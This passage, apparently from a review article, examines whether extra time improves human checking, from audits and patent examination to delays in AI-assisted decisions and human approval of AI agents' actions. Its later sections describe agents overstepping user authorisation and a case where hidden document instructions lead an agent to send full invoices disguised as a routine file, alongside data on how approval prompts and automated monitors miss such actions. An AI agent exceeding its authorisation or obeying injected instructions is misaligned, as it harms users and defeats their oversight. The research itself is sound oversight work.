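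Korea set standard audit hours by law after an accounting scandal at the shipbuilder Daewoo in 2015. The rule took effect for the 2019 financial year and sets each company's hours according to its size, complexity and other features. Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, compared listed companies in 2018 and 2019 and found that discretionary accruals became smaller on average, which they interpret as an improvement in audit quality.

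Several problems weaken this evidence. The comparison included no companies outside the rule, and other parts of the same reform also took effect, including stricter checks on large companies' internal controls. By Kim and Jeong's measure, quality fell at 984 of the 1,936 companies they could follow from one year to the next. They dropped those companies before testing whether larger increases in hours went with larger improvements. Among the remaining 952, hours had risen by an average of 14 per cent. Without the companies where quality fell, the test cannot show whether longer audits made improvement more likely.

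According to their review of earlier research, auditors moved towards the average hours that Korea's accountants' institute published as a guideline from 2011 to 2014. Those already above the average cut their hours each year, much as doctors may treat a minimum inspection time as a target. Extra hours were associated with lower discretionary accruals where auditors had been below the average, but made no significant difference where they had been above it.

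Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports a longer comparison by the Korean Accounting Association. Average audit hours rose 34 per cent, from 1,527 in 2014–2018 to 2,050 in 2019–2021, while fees rose 65 per cent. The association also counted how often an audit changed a company's profit by more than 5 per cent, which is closer to counting errors caught. Longer audits were more likely to lead to such changes, but this link weakened after the rule took effect. The extra hours may have been less productive than the earlier ones, or companies that feared the reform's tougher penalties may have prepared their accounts more carefully, leaving auditors less to correct.

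Yoon and Chung (2025), in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, studied restatements, which are a company's corrections to accounts it has already published. Across 12,970 annual reports from 2016 to 2022, both audit hours and restatements rose after the reform, and Yoon and Chung attribute 44 per cent of the rise in restatements to the extra hours. More thorough auditors may well have uncovered old errors. But risky companies get longer audits and probably also restate more often, so longer audits would be associated with more restatements even if auditors found nothing in the extra time. In a separate version of the analysis, they attribute 91 per cent of the rise to higher audit fees. Fees are largely hours multiplied by an hourly rate, so the two percentages overlap and we can't tell from them how much the hours themselves contributed.

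### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

The American patent office provides a better test because its examiners get less time for a reason unrelated to the application. An examiner reads an application, searches for *prior art* (earlier patents and publications relevant to whether the invention is new) and decides whether to grant a patent. This takes an average of 19 hours, spread over months or years. Each promotion cuts the hours allotted per application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, on the assumption that experienced examiners work faster. For an application about artificial intelligence, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 of the federal pay scale to 23.4 at grade 14.

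Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner before and after promotion, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the results. Supervisors generally assign applications randomly within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive easier applications.

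Experience is harder to rule out, because examiners gain it as they rise. As Written Description (2014), a patent law blog, notes, earlier work by Lemley and Sampat had shown that more experienced examiners grant more patents. But examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, which let Frakes and Wasserman estimate the two effects separately:

| | Average | Change from grade 7 to 14 | Change after allowing for experience |
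|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 54.6% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44.2% | – | −7.0 points |

The timing also suggests that losing hours raised grant rates. An examiner's grant rate jumped when she was promoted, then eventually fell if she stayed at the new grade, perhaps because she learned to work in the time she now had. If experience alone made examiners lenient, the rate should have kept rising. Higher salaries don't explain the jumps either, since examiners also get raises within a grade without losing any time.

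Promoted examiners may also grant more patents because they face less supervision. At the two highest steps, they gain authority to sign off some or all of their own decisions. But grants also rose at earlier promotions, where this authority doesn't change. Rejections for obviousness declined most. These take especially long to establish because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents. An examiner who had merely become careless would have had less reason to cut back on these in particular.

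The evidence that examiners searched less is weaker. After allowing for experience, the share of prior art found by examiners rather than applicants fell by only two percentage points. That share could also fall because applicants listed more documents, and the figures cover only applications that became patents.

Lost time leads to more grants, rather than more mistakes in both directions, because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can give a reason to refuse it. If she runs out of time before finding one, she has to grant the patent. A rejection is like a reviewer's flag, and less time means fewer flags, whether or not they would have been justified.

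A higher grant rate doesn't prove that examiners made more mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, but some junior examiners may use their extra hours to reject good applications. Decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, provide a rough test. Those offices were less likely to allow the patents that American examiners granted after losing time. The test is rough because fewer than half of all the American patents in the comparison got through both offices. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, later research found that applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by examiners who were short of time. That suggests the extra mistakes were mostly in granting bad patents, though applicants may decide whether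 to appeal for other reasons, such as cost.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling every examiner's hours would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points, or about 40,000 to 100,000 patents a year. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), a sceptical report in the patent trade press, calls the idea that more time means fewer bad patents Frakes and Wasserman's "hope". The scepticism is fair for these large estimates, which depend on the untested assumption that examiners would respond to gaining hours as they did to losing them.

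The patent office must examine every application, whereas an auditor can leave some invoices unchecked, so longer examinations would mean longer queues. An examiner with 1,800 hours a year could handle about 77 artificial-intelligence applications at the grade 14 allotment, but only 40 at the grade 7 allotment. Frakes and Wasserman therefore don't claim that the present allotments are wrong for the office's budget. They later proposed enlarging the budget by charging applicants higher fees. According to Jotwell, this would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million through shorter disputes with applicants and fewer lawsuits.

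## Do delays built into software make people check more carefully?

The patent office changes how long examiners take by changing the hours it allots them, but software can control the timing of each decision. A program can block answers for ten seconds, or withhold its advice until the user has had time to think. Users can't skip these delays the way doctors could ignore the minimum times that hospitals set for colonoscopy. But how much of the wait users spend checking depends largely on what they can do in the meantime.

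| Device | What the user sees while waiting | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Locked button: "approve" stays inactive for some seconds | The item and any advice about it | Check again, or look away |
| Delayed recommendation: the advice appears later than the item | The item without the advice | Form her own opinion |
| Required task: she must answer a question or type something first | The item and the task | Do the task, carefully or not |
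| Selective pause: a delay or warning appears only on doubtful items | The item and a sign that it may be wrong | Look for the reason for the doubt |

A locked button often delays users only after they have made up their minds. As with radiologists, they are then more likely to use the extra time to notice something they overlooked than to change their judgement of what they have seen. The lock can at least prevent accidental clicks. For example, Firefox briefly disables the confirmation button in some security dialogs so that a click meant for something else doesn't activate it.

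Delaying a recommendation gives people time to think before they see it, when their own thinking is most likely to affect the decision. But they need something to examine in the meantime, such as the X-ray a doctor can study while waiting for the software's analysis. Someone waiting for a chatbot to write a letter has nothing to check yet.

Users can't get past a required task just by waiting, but the task directs their attention only to what it covers. A nurse who has to type the patient's name before giving a drug will probably notice a wrong name but may still miss a wrong dose. A selective pause gives users time and shows them that an item is more doubtful than the rest, but it doesn't help them catch errors in items that the software rates as high-confidence.

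### Waiting for the advice

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), people did simple visual recognition tasks, online or in person, with advice from an algorithm that arrived quickly or was deliberately delayed. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that when the advice was slow, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". If the delay had only made people more suspicious, they would have followed both less. In interviews, people said they had often used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's.

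Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a longer delay alongside two other devices. They paid 199 people online to look at pictures of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, and for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had one of three designs meant to make them reason before accepting advice, which Buçinca and colleagues call *cognitive forcing*, a term from medicine:

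- They waited 30 seconds for the advice, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
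| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who picked the right ingredient. People given cognitive forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement the 30-second wait would have produced alone.

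The last row of the table shows that people were no more accurate overall, even though they caught more of the AI's errors, so the gain may not be worth having. Judging by the published averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67 per cent with cognitive forcing. That five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more as the AI improves. Cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points if the AI were wrong only once in 20 times and people's success rates with right and wrong advice stayed the same.

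### More time with the advice on the screen

A locked button usually gives people extra time after they have seen the advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this extra time helps people move away from the software's answer. In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They practised on 15 students, and the experimenters told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. They then judged 36 more students in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on until the time ran out.

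In eight of the 36 cases, the experimenters had seeded an error by reversing a correct prediction. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The improvement could plausibly be from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

The time limit in this experiment was a deadline as well as a minimum wait. People in the 10-second blocks may have done badly because they had to hurry, in which case we can learn little from their results about making an unhurried person wait. Rastogi and colleagues chose the range of times after a short trial suggested that it ran from the minimum people needed to an amount that was enough for them. Even so, 32 of the 47 said they used all the available time only occasionally, rarely or never.

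The extra time also seems to have helped much less with the AI's own errors. In the 28 cases that the experimenters didn't alter, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, but people disagreed with it only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. The seeded errors were probably easier to notice because each one contradicted a prediction that the AI had got right from the same facts. The AI's own errors tended to involve students whose results didn't match their records. Another 15 seconds with the record wouldn't reveal, for example, that a student with good grades and no absences would fail.

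### Pausing only over doubtful cases

If extra time helps mainly when the advice is wrong, software could reserve it for cases where the AI is unsure. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by having 479 people judge 40 students with advice from an AI. They hid three of the ten facts about each student from the AI, so that people knew something it didn't. The AI was unsure about half of the students. One group had 25 seconds for each of those students and 10 for each of the others, while a second had 17.5 seconds for every student. A third had the same limits as the first and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

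| | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 seconds for everyone | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 25 or 10 seconds, at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| 25 seconds when the AI was unsure | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |
| No AI, 25 seconds for everyone | 61.8% | 61.9% |

Shifting time to the doubtful cases made almost no difference unless a label told people why they had it. The label alone may have caused the improvement, since no group saw it without the extra time. People who had the longer times but no label also agreed with the AI less often when it was confident (84 per cent against 88). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending so long on the AI's worst predictions led these people to underrate it.

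The AI was right about 70 per cent of the time in the half of cases where it was confident, and 60 per cent of the time overall, so 6 of its 16 errors were in cases that people had only 10 seconds to review. People working without the AI were right only 30 per cent of the time on those six, so hurrying reviewers did little harm in this experiment, but it would do more harm to reviewers who could have caught such errors.

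Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine a version without any timed delay, which they call *selective friction*. The software always shows its prediction, and adds a yellow flag when its uncertainty passes a threshold. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the software gives a probability p that a borrower will repay, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

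This is 0 when the software gives a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, and 1 when it gives 50 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 would flag every borrower with a probability between about 24 and 76 per cent.

Their paper is an analysis of British law, not an experiment, and they call the effect on the quality of decisions uncertain. They prefer flagging an uncertain prediction to hiding it, because hiding it throws away information and sends some people through a different process. But a flag can do harm. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in the software's training data, so members of those groups will get more flags. A lender who sees a flag beside a favourable prediction may take it as a reason to refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that when people overrule such predictions, most of their decisions are no better than random or favour groups that are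 already advantaged.

### When a delay makes the answer look better

People may read a delay as a sign of effort. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for three short writing or advice tasks. The chatbot began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay made no significant difference to how many requests people sent or how often they copied, edited or regenerated answers. But people rated the answers as more thoughtful after the two longer delays (6.1 on a seven-point scale) than after the 2-second delay (5.8), although the same AI model wrote them all.

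That result is worrying for anyone who adds a delay to make people more critical. Among the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they used the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning their next request. Tan and colleagues did not test whether people caught errors, so the higher ratings may not have led anyone to accept a bad answer.

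*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) reports the opposite reaction. In seven studies with 1,928 people in total, participants judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, but they trusted slow predictions more when a person had made them. The studies suggest that people see slowness as effort in both cases but don't always see effort as a good sign. For example, people may take a nine-second wait as a good sign when a chatbot is writing a slogan but as a sign of difficulty when a program is making a forecast.

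Neither reaction helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Park's participants were better at this, perhaps because they could compare each answer with their own estimate.

### What the waiting costs

A ten-second lock on each of 300 decisions a day can add as much as 50 minutes to a reviewer's work. It adds less if she would have spent several seconds on each item anyway. The lock only delays decisions she would have made in under ten seconds, and many of those items are easy and correct.

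In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people found the cognitive forcing designs more complex than immediate advice. They were best at resisting wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its software by staff preference might choose the version that let the most errors through. People who enjoy hard thinking liked cognitive forcing less than immediate advice, but they gained more from it than other people did on the study's strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. The two groups gained about equally in spotting the right ingredient.

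Participants in the chatbot study were more patient. Only 7 per cent of those who noticed a delay called it frustrating or disruptive. But people sent five or six requests on average, so even those with a 20-second delay waited only about two minutes in a session of about 25 minutes. They also had no deadline. Staff with a queue to clear may well be less tolerant.

People may also turn to other tasks during long waits. Tan and colleagues cite rules of thumb from earlier research that attention drifts after about 10 seconds and people become likely to switch tasks at around 15. Some of their participants used the pauses for other things. A reviewer who answers an email during a 30-second lock may have to reread the item afterward, as a third of the interrupted code reviewers described earlier did.

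Some people will try to get around the delay. If each item's timer starts when the reviewer opens it, she can open ten items in separate tabs and wait for all of them at once. A program can prevent this by pausing the timer whenever the tab is hidden. In the chatbot study, some people avoided waits by putting more into each request. That may have been harmless, but a reviewer who did the same might submit 20 items for approval in one batch.

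Sargeant and colleagues say that warnings also lose their force if people see them too often. They describe a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required five written warnings with every report from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. They doubt that these warnings make judges much more sceptical. The same warnings appear with good and bad predictions, so they don't help judges work out which to doubt.

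### Waiting alone and waiting with something to do

An experimenter can test whether people benefit from the thinking or merely from the delay by giving two groups the same wait and requiring only one of them to think. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design. In the study, 398 people wrote a short essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. The other two groups began with a chatbot that only gave guidance. In the "Engage-to-Unlock" group, the chatbot would write text once the person's own draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Each person in the "Time-Matched Unlock" group got the same access after waiting as long as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group had, regardless of what they had written.

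Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without AI help. Four of the passages contained a planted error. Some errors were misreports of a source, and others were conclusions that the source didn't support.

| | Text from the start | Unlocked by engagement | Unlocked at a matched time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing the essay | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Requests to the chatbot | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
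| Minutes judging the passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages detected | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Detected and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People who had to engage with the task finished judging the passages about three minutes sooner than those who only had to wait, and found about as many flaws. Su and colleagues suggest that early work on the essay had helped the faster group understand the sources better. If so, a manager who judged people by review time would have mistaken the best-prepared group for the most careless. The differences in detection were not significant, so there is no sign that either kind of delay helped people catch more errors.

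The experiment also shows that a timer reveals little about what people are doing. Of the 60 people who got access at a matched time, only 22 had by then written the position and argument required of the other group, and 16 had written nothing. Some of those 16 may have been using the time sensibly by reading the sources.

The comparison between the two delayed groups is weaker than it looks, partly because Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group later instead of assigning people at random. A timer fault also kept 14 of that group's 94 members from getting access on schedule. In all, 34 of the 94 submitted their essays without getting access, compared with 9 of the 107 people who had to earn it. The delay applied to getting help with writing, and participants looked for errors afterwards, with no delay. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if people had to wait,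 or think, before approving the item that contained the error.

Research on email comes closer to that situation. Phishing emails contain links that look genuine but lead to fraudulent sites. In 2017 Volkamer and colleagues tested a tool called TORPEDO, which shows the real address beside the link, highlights the part that identifies the site, and keeps the link inactive for a few seconds. People who used it judged 85 per cent of phishing emails correctly, compared with 43 per cent for people who saw the address only at the bottom of the window. The tool also came with an explanation of how to recognise phishing, so the delay may have contributed little. In 2019 Petelka, Zou and Schaub used a task instead of a timer. They disabled the suspicious link, so that people had to click the real address inside a warning to continue. Among 701 people, this reduced clicks on phishing links more than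 warnings that left the link working.

In 2013 and 2014, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested how people respond to security dialogs once they are used to the interruption. They had people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, then changed a line of text in it to see who would respond. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded by about two-thirds. More people responded when the dialog delayed them before they could dismiss it. Repetition reduced this benefit with some designs, but not with the two that made people interact with the line of text itself. This is the best evidence that a task can remain effective after people have learned to wait through a delay, although it concerns one changed line in a known place. A reviewer who doesn't know where the error is would need a task that made her examine the whole item, which could take as long as the review.

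## How well do people catch the errors of AI agents, and does time tell?

People review AI agents' work at two main points. Before an agent acts, it may show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action, such as deleting a folder. The prompt may be a single line, and it often interrupts other work. After the agent finishes, someone may judge the result, such as new code or the answer to a question. Some products also ask people to approve a plan. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks people to approve its plan first and the finished code change later.

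### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the coding agent's maker, Anthropic, describes an experiment on approval prompts. The company had 1,053 paid testers work in an environment set up for the study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

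The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They may have become habituated, responding less to a prompt they had seen many times. They had also learned that prompts were nearly always harmless, an expectation that makes people miss rare targets in visual searches too. Hasty testers may also have got through more prompts, so unless the researchers randomised when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

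Anthropic doesn't report how long testers spent on each prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the testers who refused had looked longer, or whether people late in a session missed more because they decided faster.

The testers also had no projects of their own at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and some may have recognised the danger but assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic published the result to support making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. For these reasons, 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a command that threatened their own files. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were low from the start.

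The published results don't include the testers' false alarm rate. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands equally often, their d′, which measures how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones, was only about 0.8.

The automated check makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says the check is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

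Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Anthropic didn't assign users to a method and compared only flagged sessions. Suppose the monitoring flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automated ones would contain serious harm, so the lower percentage wouldn't mean that the automated check was safer.

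### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic takes users' approval of 97 per cent of prompts as a sign that many click without reading. That may be true, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses all the dangerous ones and no others will approve 99.9 per cent.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may well read plans more carefully than single commands, but there is also more in a plan to disagree with, and someone can reject a safe, workable one because she prefers another approach. A researcher would have to plant errors in both plans and commands to compare how well people catch them.

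The people who still answer prompts are also a selected group, and approval rates leave out the actions that people no longer look at. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions, and spending longer on the request wouldn't reveal them. The reports can't show how often a prompt prevented damage, because users don't report damage that didn't happen.

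As people gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, usually less than a minute.)

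Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would occur even if they monitored no more closely, because a user who has switched off approval prompts has to interrupt to stop an action she could otherwise have refused. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many errors users caught. In a sample of 500,000, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

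Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models also supervise complex work less closely. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Longer tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical, and the work is also harder to judge.

### Seconds per approval

Two experiments measured both how long people spent on approvals and how many unsafe or unrequested actions they refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

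One group approved or refused all 18 actions, taking about 8 seconds per prompt and blocking 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions. A second group saw prompts for only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, because an AI model had already allowed the other eight. They took about 12 seconds per prompt and blocked 53.9 per cent. The difference in blocking could easily be due to chance, but the extra seconds did not appear to help. The model had probably removed the easiest decisions, which would raise the average time even if people were no more careful.

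The first group caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The assistant overstepped in 7 of 18 actions rather than once in a long session, and the prompts explained each action in plain language. Some approvals also weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, but 30 of the group's 34 people allowed it, perhaps because they thought it helpful. Leaving out that action, they blocked 68 per cent of the actions in which the assistant overstepped.

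A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action individually. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this, and part of the group joined later instead of being randomly assigned.

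Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people on a harder kind of error. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the total of each supplier's invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier.

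Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| The exact action | 23.4 seconds | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
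| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 33.2 seconds | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

(The d′ values are calculated from the refusal rates.) From the first display to the third, people took longer and caught more. But they also had more to read, and they needed the extra facts to recognise many of the unsafe requests. Someone who sees only the short description can't learn what is in the file, even if they spend 38 seconds thinking.

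With the fourth display, people decided about five seconds faster than with the log and approved fewer unsafe requests. The gain in speed is fairly well supported, but the drop in unsafe approvals is less certain, with a plausible range from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more.

People with fuller displays also refused safe requests more often, so some of the improvement came from a greater willingness to refuse any request. If people using the fourth display had been as reluctant to refuse as those using the first, they would have caught about 65 per cent of the unsafe requests instead of 76, still a large improvement on 45 per cent.

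Hossain and colleagues compared people who used different displays. They didn't compare fast and slow decisions made with the same display, so their results can't show whether anyone would catch more by slowing down. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people would probably refuse a smaller share of unsafe requests if only one request in a thousand were unsafe.

### Time spent on finished work

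The clearest link between time and success comes from the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, described earlier. Successful tasks took about five minutes longer than failed ones. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, one that the required automatic checks missed. Participants found and repaired it in 28 of these tasks (39 per cent). The link between time and success held after the researchers accounted for task order and for several tasks coming from the same person, with an odds ratio of 5.32 (plausible range 2.50 to 11.35).

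Part of this link exists because catching an error led to repairs, and the recorded times included those repairs. A three-minute repair would account for three of the five minutes' difference. Repairs could also explain some of the extra time without typing in successful tasks, if people were waiting for the agent to correct its code.

People also didn't find more defects in the tasks that took longest on average. One program treated back-to-back gym classes as a single class. Twelve people spent an average of 8.7 minutes on it, and only one resolved the defect. Another program ignored refunds when adding up members' bills. People spent an average of 6.1 minutes on it, and 9 out of 12 resolved the defect.

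*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that searches the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the third study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Timing ended when they gave their verdict, and they did not have to repair anything, so the recorded times include no repair work.

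Each person judged some answers with the standard record of the agent's steps and others with a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. When the answer was wrong, the average times were:

| | Error caught | Error missed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 271 seconds | 252 seconds |
| New display | 230 seconds | 234 seconds |

With either display, people took about as long when they missed an error as when they caught one. The study was small, and a timer turned red after five minutes, which probably kept slow reviewers from taking much longer. Still, when the measured time excluded repairs, the large difference from the coding experiment didn't appear.

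The new display helped people catch errors faster but not more often. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the standard record and 77 per cent with the new display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The gain came entirely from correct answers, as people rejected two of them with the standard record and none with the new display.

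In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three other ways of summarising an agent's work. When the answer was wrong, people using a list of requirements and assumptions caught the error 65 per cent of the time and took an average of 542 seconds. The figures were 52 per cent and 294 seconds with a written summary linked to evidence, and 39 per cent and 427 seconds with a flowchart. The detection rate was highest with the display people spent longest on, but second highest with the one they spent the least time on. Each display also came with different questions, and people were talking aloud as they worked, so neither the detection rates nor the times can be reliably compared.

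People using the flowchart often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked sensible, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong price at one of them. In the first study, which tested the standard record during live tasks, the agent had to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six cases it couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three worked out the correct answer.

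### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task with a silent defect, which helps explain why extra minutes may not have been enough. In the 43 tasks where people failed to resolve the defect, their checking broke down at different points:

| Where the checking broke down | Tasks |
|---|---|
| They ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| They made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
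| They tested for a specific problem, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came after general checks. A reviewer who reruns the same example ten times will take longer and learn nothing new. She could expose the billing defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total is zero. That test takes seconds once she has thought of it. Extra time would help if she used it to think of such a test.

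People improved with practice. They resolved 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second. They went beyond the compulsory check about 92 per cent of the time in both halves, but in the second half they recognised the defect more often when they did. They had seen their first results by then, so they may have been more suspicious as well as more skilled. Programming skill was also associated with success. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six or seven people in each group. Previous experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

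A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. In some tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, so people could see that something was wrong. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one task with correct code came in between.

The 11 tasks came from only six people, so a few unusually careless or unlucky participants could have produced this drop. Some defects were much harder than others, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the effect is real, it resembles the visual search experiments in which frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. It would also mean that people relaxed again after just one correct result.

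### Confidence and detection

Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.30 when they succeeded and 4.12 when they failed. Seeing their results at the halfway point barely changed this, with averages of 4.22 and 3.94 in the second half. A manager who rechecked only the work that people felt unsure about would have missed most of these defects.

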